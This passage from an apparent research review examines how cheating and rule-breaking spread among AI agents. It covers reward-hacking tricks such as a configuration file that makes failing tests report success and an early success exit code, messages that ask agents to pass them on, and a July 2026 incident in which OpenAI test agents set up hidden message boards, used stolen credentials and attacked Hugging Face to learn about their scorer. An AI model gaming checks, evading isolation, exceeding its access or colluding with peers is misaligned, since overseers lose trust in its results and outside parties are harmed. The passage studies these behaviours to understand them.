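A separate experiment suggests why. When agents saw six honest teammates whose code failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. The six failures suggest that honest work will not pass, and many agents may have found the same workaround on their own. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that copies of one model readily make the same choice. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave a code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Several agents cheating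 in the same way at the same time is therefore weak evidence that the cheating spread between them.

The rise from 11% to 30% may combine imitation with more agents giving up on solving the problems honestly. A matching network without a planted cheater would separate the two effects, but Vaid's design did not include one. The gap between 44% and 2% does not establish imitation either, because Vaid did not assign the neighbours' cheating at random. Agents are more likely to have a cheating neighbour in later rounds, in networks without warnings and on problems that are easy to cheat on, and these conditions could themselves lead agents to cheat.

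How far cheating spread depended heavily on the problem. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. This is almost exactly the number of live agents in four networks over four rounds, so the planted cheater seems to have had no imitators in a third of the networks. The model was the same and each agent still had six neighbours, so the growth number R describes a model on a particular task, and a value measured on one problem may not apply to another.

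Warnings reduced cheating, and the other influences cannot explain the difference because Vaid controlled which networks received them. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating was at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. Cheating also spread less with warnings in the chat experiment. An unlabelled cheat raised cheating by about 58 percentage points, which with six readers gives an R of 3.5. With one warning, the increase was about 15 points, for an R of 0.9.

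### Cheats that pass from model to model

Hu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, studied cheats that arose in training. They used reinforcement learning to train small open models on hard programming tasks, with a weak check that a program could pass without solving the task, and the models learned to exploit it. One model, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, added a configuration file that made failing tests report success. Another, based on Gemma-3-12B, ended the test program with a success code before it could record a failure. The researchers then showed other models passing submissions from one of these two, presented as a teammate's examples, and had them write code for a different task. They counted a submission as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak check and failed a stricter one.

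The table shows how often six commercial models adopted the configuration-file trick after ten examples. The last column covers only attempts that failed at first, after which the model saw the error report and could revise its code:

| Model | Cheated at the first attempt | Cheated while revising failed code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 36.7% |
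| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% |

The first column seems to contradict Vaid, who found imitation in every OpenAI model and none in Claude Opus 5.5. But the two studies tested different versions of these models, and the Claude models in the table differ widely from one another. The tasks also differed. Vaid's agents could never pass honestly, whereas honest code could pass Hu and colleagues' check, so a model that programmed well often had no need to cheat. The last column covers cases where an honest attempt had already failed, and there GPT-5.5 looks much less resistant. But that column is biased too, because it leaves out attempts in which a model cheated successfully straight away, as Claude Opus 4.7 usually did. The results do not support a ranking of companies.

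A low rate can also have more than one cause. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time in Vaid's experiments, so it had understood the problem. But some of the small models that Hu and colleagues tested may have been unable to recognise the trick or make it work.

Several of the results fit the view that agents copy whatever seems useful. The configuration file, which looks like ordinary test setup, spread more than the abrupt exit in most of the models that imitated either one. When an agent combined the work of one cheating teammate and three honest ones, it often kept the cheat if no honest solution had passed the check, but almost never if one had.

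Justifications seem to help cheating spread too. On hard tasks, Hu and colleagues passed code along a chain of agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only the first agent saw the original cheater's work. The exit trick became more common along the chain, and comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive. The estimated growth number was above 1 when the code included such comments. An agent could take a justification as evidence that the trick is acceptable, but the comments also give it more text to copy.

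Cheating spread even through plans written in ordinary language. When the Qwen-based cheater wrote the plan and another model wrote the code, most of the models tested cheated on at least some problems, compared with almost none when a clean model wrote the plan. The coding models had no cheating code to copy, but their job was to carry out the plan, so the result partly reflects obedience to a role.

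Separate AI reviewers blocked most cheats before delivery, but most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the check. The reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

### Punished peers and messages that ask to be passed on

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested whether agents learn from what happens to a rule-breaker. Twelve models each acted as a purchasing assistant choosing a supplier. The prompt mentioned an environmental regulation, and suppliers with the required certificate cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt described a small fine and an unlikely audit, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier in 8% of cases. Adding that a peer had been fined raised this to 92%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 12% to 80%.

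News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the effect was statistically significant in only two models, Nemotron 3 Super (41 points) and Grok (28 points). Some of the others rarely complied anyway, so their rates had little room to fall. The agents read a sentence about a peer but never saw one act, which suggests that they were drawing inferences from the reported consequences rather than copying behaviour. News of a fine may also have clarified the rule, because the prompt had said only that a regulation "covering purchases over $1k" existed.

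An urgent deadline, with no peers involved, had an even larger effect. Under the same weak enforcement, it lowered compliance to 9% or less in all twelve models. A group of agents with the same deadline could therefore all break a rule without influencing one another.

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied ideas that come with instructions to pass them on. They evolved the texts by having a language model repeatedly vary those that had spread best. In teams of six coding agents, harmless ideas such as devotion to whales spread more easily than harmful ones. A text promoting AI supremacy persuaded Gemini 3 Flash but not GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. General ability did not guarantee resistance, though, since GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to texts containing requests for a concrete action, such as running an unknown installation script.

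Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost immune to them, even to texts evolved to get past the warning. Vaid's warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In the experiment with self-spreading ideas, the agents got the warning before they saw the idea, and no official check had approved the idea. Either difference could explain why the warning worked better there.

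The most successful texts often told agents to save and resend them word for word. Agents then reproduced long passages exactly, and their messages to one another show that they did so because they had agreed to the instruction. Identical wording therefore doesn't prove in-context copying, which may have occurred even where agents wrote original code.

Wu and colleagues tested whether an agent would continue a deviation that another model had started. A model with weakened safety training began a harmful task and stopped just before the prohibited step. A second agent then received this history as its own, with the single instruction "Continue". Across four models, agents took the prohibited step in 40% to 95% of the 20 scenarios, whereas they caused harm in 0% to 5% of normal tasks. The rate was also 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when agents received the harmful request directly.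 The history contained that request too, so the increase comes from the work already done. This resembles the second problem in Vaid's experiment, where agents continued a conversation that contained their own cheating. Wu and colleagues state that they did not observe a deviation spreading by itself through a group.

### From quiz answers to broken rules

Some findings from the quiz experiments also hold for rule-breaking. The first example has most of the effect. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%, and seeing two more added only 4 points. Agents also follow others more when they have no good answer of their own, which here means no honest code that passes.

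Rule-breaking can spread even when most of the group is honest. In Vaid's experiments, one cheater among six teammates was enough for 61 of 80 agents to cheat. By contrast, conformity to a wrong answer almost disappeared in Bellina and colleagues' picture tests when half of the peers were right. Honest teammates can outvote a wrong answer, but a working trick still works when they fail without it, and an agent can confirm this by running the test. The majority force measures how agents respond to the share of peers on each side, so it would not capture this effect.

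Reasoning halved conformity in Soffer and colleagues' tests, where a model that thinks for longer can find the right answer. But in Vaid's experiments, Luna reasoned before it acted and still imitated nearly every accepted cheat. More reasoning could not produce an honest solution that passed, and Luna could use its reasoning to justify the cheat. Agents often cited the earlier acceptance as their reason for cheating, although such explanations can leave out the real cause.

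A model's willingness to conform on harmless questions is also a poor guide to whether it will imitate a violation. In Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's word test, ten peers raised Claude Opus 5.5's use of their word by 33 points. But the same model reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

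## The Hugging Face incident as evidence of peer influence

In July 2026, hundreds of agents broke rules together outside any experiment on peer influence. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. It ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some found a way to exchange messages, and many of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings the same month in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

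About 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw. Many of these tasks were impossible, and the agents assigned to them looked for other ways to get a passing score. They believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work to check how they had succeeded, and they hoped to learn more about the scorer from data held by Hugging Face. The attack on Hugging Face was therefore part of an attempt at reward hacking.

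### Who joined, when and why

One agent posted Hugging Face login credentials on the board on July 10, and a few others tried to use them. Early the next morning the same agent made a first breakthrough, which another agent reproduced and posted. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part at that point. The share then rose quickly. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period joined, though some perhaps only briefly.

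Of the 1,200 agents, 700 took part in the attack. Nearly all the agents on the board during the attack joined it, so many of the other 500 probably did not decline to take part but had stopped running before it began or arrived after it had wound down.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and list the reasons each had written down. An agent could have several:

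| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

These counts are rough because the investigators did not have time to check them in detail. For the analysis, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so it may have made the agents' motives look better than they were.

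Agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside the task, but few acted on this. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another avoided an action that could have shut down some of Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board for permission to email a dataset's owner, then dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

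### Acting alike without influence

The agents shared a small number of models, similar instructions, one set of tasks and the same incentive to pass. Many of them could therefore have attacked Hugging Face without influencing one another.

The number of attackers alone does not show how many of the attacks peers caused. Suppose each of the 533 agents had a 90% probability of attacking, whether or not it read messages about others doing so. About 480 would attack, and peers would have caused none of the attacks. If the probability were instead 20% without the messages and 90% with them, about 480 would still attack after reading them, but peers would have caused most of the attacks.

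OpenAI attributes the incident partly to messages that caused other models "to deviate from their goal". But its report also contains considerable evidence for shared causes. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. At most about 15 of the other 700 were discussed there. Having an impossible task was evidently a major reason agents ended up on the board. Agents were also more likely to take part in it the longer they reasoned.

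Training is another shared cause. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In one of the training runs that contributed to the model, attempts to probe systems outside the task became more frequent, and some earned rewards. One agent tried to get around its internet restrictions on May 8, four days before the first known message on an earlier board. Agents could therefore break this kind of rule without a message from a peer.

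The agents' instructions and software also mattered. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily models attacked systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, switching to the instructions and software of its coding product could reduce this tendency by more than 99%. An agent's surroundings can therefore greatly change its behavior without any influence from peers.

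The source of the agents' shared false belief that OpenAI's scorer was strict is just as hard to trace. The scorer did not read transcripts, so the agents could have passed with an answer they had already worked out by illegitimate means. Agents on the board told one another that the scorer was strict, but they had also read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym and had based their belief on it. An agent could have picked up the mistake from its peers, the paper or both.

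### Comparisons that could separate the two

Four kinds of comparison would help to distinguish influence from similar agents acting alike:

| Comparison | What influence predicts | What the two reports contain |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that read the board and agents that did not | Readers attack more often | No attack rate for agents that did not use the board |
| Behaviour before and after a message | A change soon after agents read it | Estimated times for agents' actions, and a steep rise after the posted breakthrough |
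| Runs with and without a shared channel | Fewer attacks without the channel | No run without a channel |
| The path of one idea between agents | Agents use the idea after reading about it | A few traced cases |

A simple comparison of agents that read the board with agents that didn't would be biased. Agents with impossible tasks and more time to reason were more likely to find the board, and they probably had more reason to cheat whether or not they read it. A fairer test would give a random half of the agents access to the board and compare the two halves.

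The timing is better evidence of influence. Agents had started in several batches over a few days, so time spent on the task does not easily explain why so many changed course on July 11. Some also named a message as their reason. One agent read about the breakthrough, judged it more important than its own project, and switched. The times are estimates, but in a test on known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the correct time, which is accurate enough for a change that took hours.

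Agents can change their behavior at the same time because of an outside event rather than because they influenced one another. Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably shut them down. From the timing alone, an observer might have concluded that the agents had agreed to stop.

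### Ideas that agents copied or invented again

The spread of mailboxes shows how a detailed record can separate copying from repeated invention, which a count of mailboxes could not do. On July 9, an agent created a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one because the main list had become too long. It described this in its reasoning as a new convention, so Wijk and colleagues believe it came up with the idea independently. The first clear case of copying they found came about eight hours after that, when an agent inspected a peer's mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the same convention.

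The agent that started the main board had posted a request for help, and others had found the request and replied in the same way. It concluded that many agents had discovered messaging simultaneously, apparently without realising that its own message had prompted them. It also did not know that other agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier.

The clearest evidence that messages changed agents' choices comes from tests that some agents ran at the risk of failing their own tasks, to gather information that only other agents could use. One agent still had a large budget and worried that stopping would forfeit its chance of success, but it agreed to run the test after others urged it to. Another promised to run a test, then tried to delay it by two hours. A peer pressed it to keep its promise, and its reasoning suggests that it did. An isolated agent would have had no reason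 to run such tests. These cases show that agents who were already cheating influenced one another to cooperate, but they don't show that peer influence led agents to start cheating.

### A new method or a new willingness

The posted breakthrough may have increased participation on July 11 by making agents more willing to attack Hugging Face, or by giving a working method to agents that were already willing. In both cases, agents would have joined soon after reading the message, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right. Vaid's experiments with faulty tests raised the same question.

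An experimenter could separate the two by giving isolated agents the same credentials and method in an ordinary file that does not mention other agents. If the isolated agents attacked as often as the agents on the board did, peers would have mattered mainly as a source of information. Neither report describes such a test.

A small experiment modelled on the incident offers indirect evidence. In *Peer pressure works on AI agents*, Laurmaa (2026), an engineer at the security company Check Point, asked an agent to write a financial report that required a file from a prohibited folder. The agent could open the folder from the start, so it did not need anyone to show it how. Before each step, it read updates from ten teammates, all scripted by Laurmaa.

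The agent opened the folder in 44% of runs when all the teammates kept to the rule, and in 98% when eight of them promised to obey it but later reported opening the folder. These teammates did not give reasons or ask the agent to open it too. Since the agent already had access, their reports must have worked mainly by making it more willing to break the rule.

Direct persuasion had the opposite effect. In a separate series of runs, the agent broke the rule 33% of the time without persuasion. The rate fell to 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, 9% when they argued that the benefits outweighed the cost, and 17% when a teammate asked for a favour in return for earlier help.

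The experiment shows that peers can change an agent's willingness to break a rule, but not how much peers influenced the agents at OpenAI. Laurmaa tested a single unnamed model and adjusted the task until the agent broke the rule about half the time. An agent with a firmer inclination either way would probably have responded less to its peers. The source is also a short company article, with less detail than a research paper would give.

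### What the written reasons can show

Across more than 400 violations, Laurmaa's agent never gave a teammate's behaviour as a reason, even though that behaviour had more than doubled the violation rate. The number of agents in the Hugging Face sample that mentioned helping peers, 21, is therefore not a reliable count of those that peers influenced. Other agents may have been influenced without mentioning it, and some of the 21 may have been justifying something they would have done anyway.

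With that caution, much of the documented reasoning fits inference from others. The posted breakthrough was good evidence that an attack could work, and nearly all the agents in the sample expected it to help them learn about the scorer. There is less evidence that agents inferred the attack was allowed. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that decided the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, writing "task impossible, peers doing it". It may have taken its peers' behaviour as a sign that the rule did not matter in practice, or only used that behaviour as an excuse.

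Sycophantic deference could explain why a quarter of the sample mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and why one agent wrote "We should obey collective" before a risky test. But OpenAI had trained models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they carried this habit over to improvised channels. An agent with this habit might accept a task from a peer even if it had no tendency to seek approval. Laurmaa's results are also evidence against a simple wish to please, because the agent copied its teammates' actions but resisted their requests.

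In-context copying may have contributed. By the afternoon of July 11, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack, so an agent that read them had many examples to continue. But agents did not repeat everything they read. After one agent tried to force a restart of its own system and never reported back, others warned against repeating the test, and agents became much more cautious about such attempts. Copying alone would not explain this change, because a description of the method was still on the board. The agents may have treated the silence as evidence of danger.
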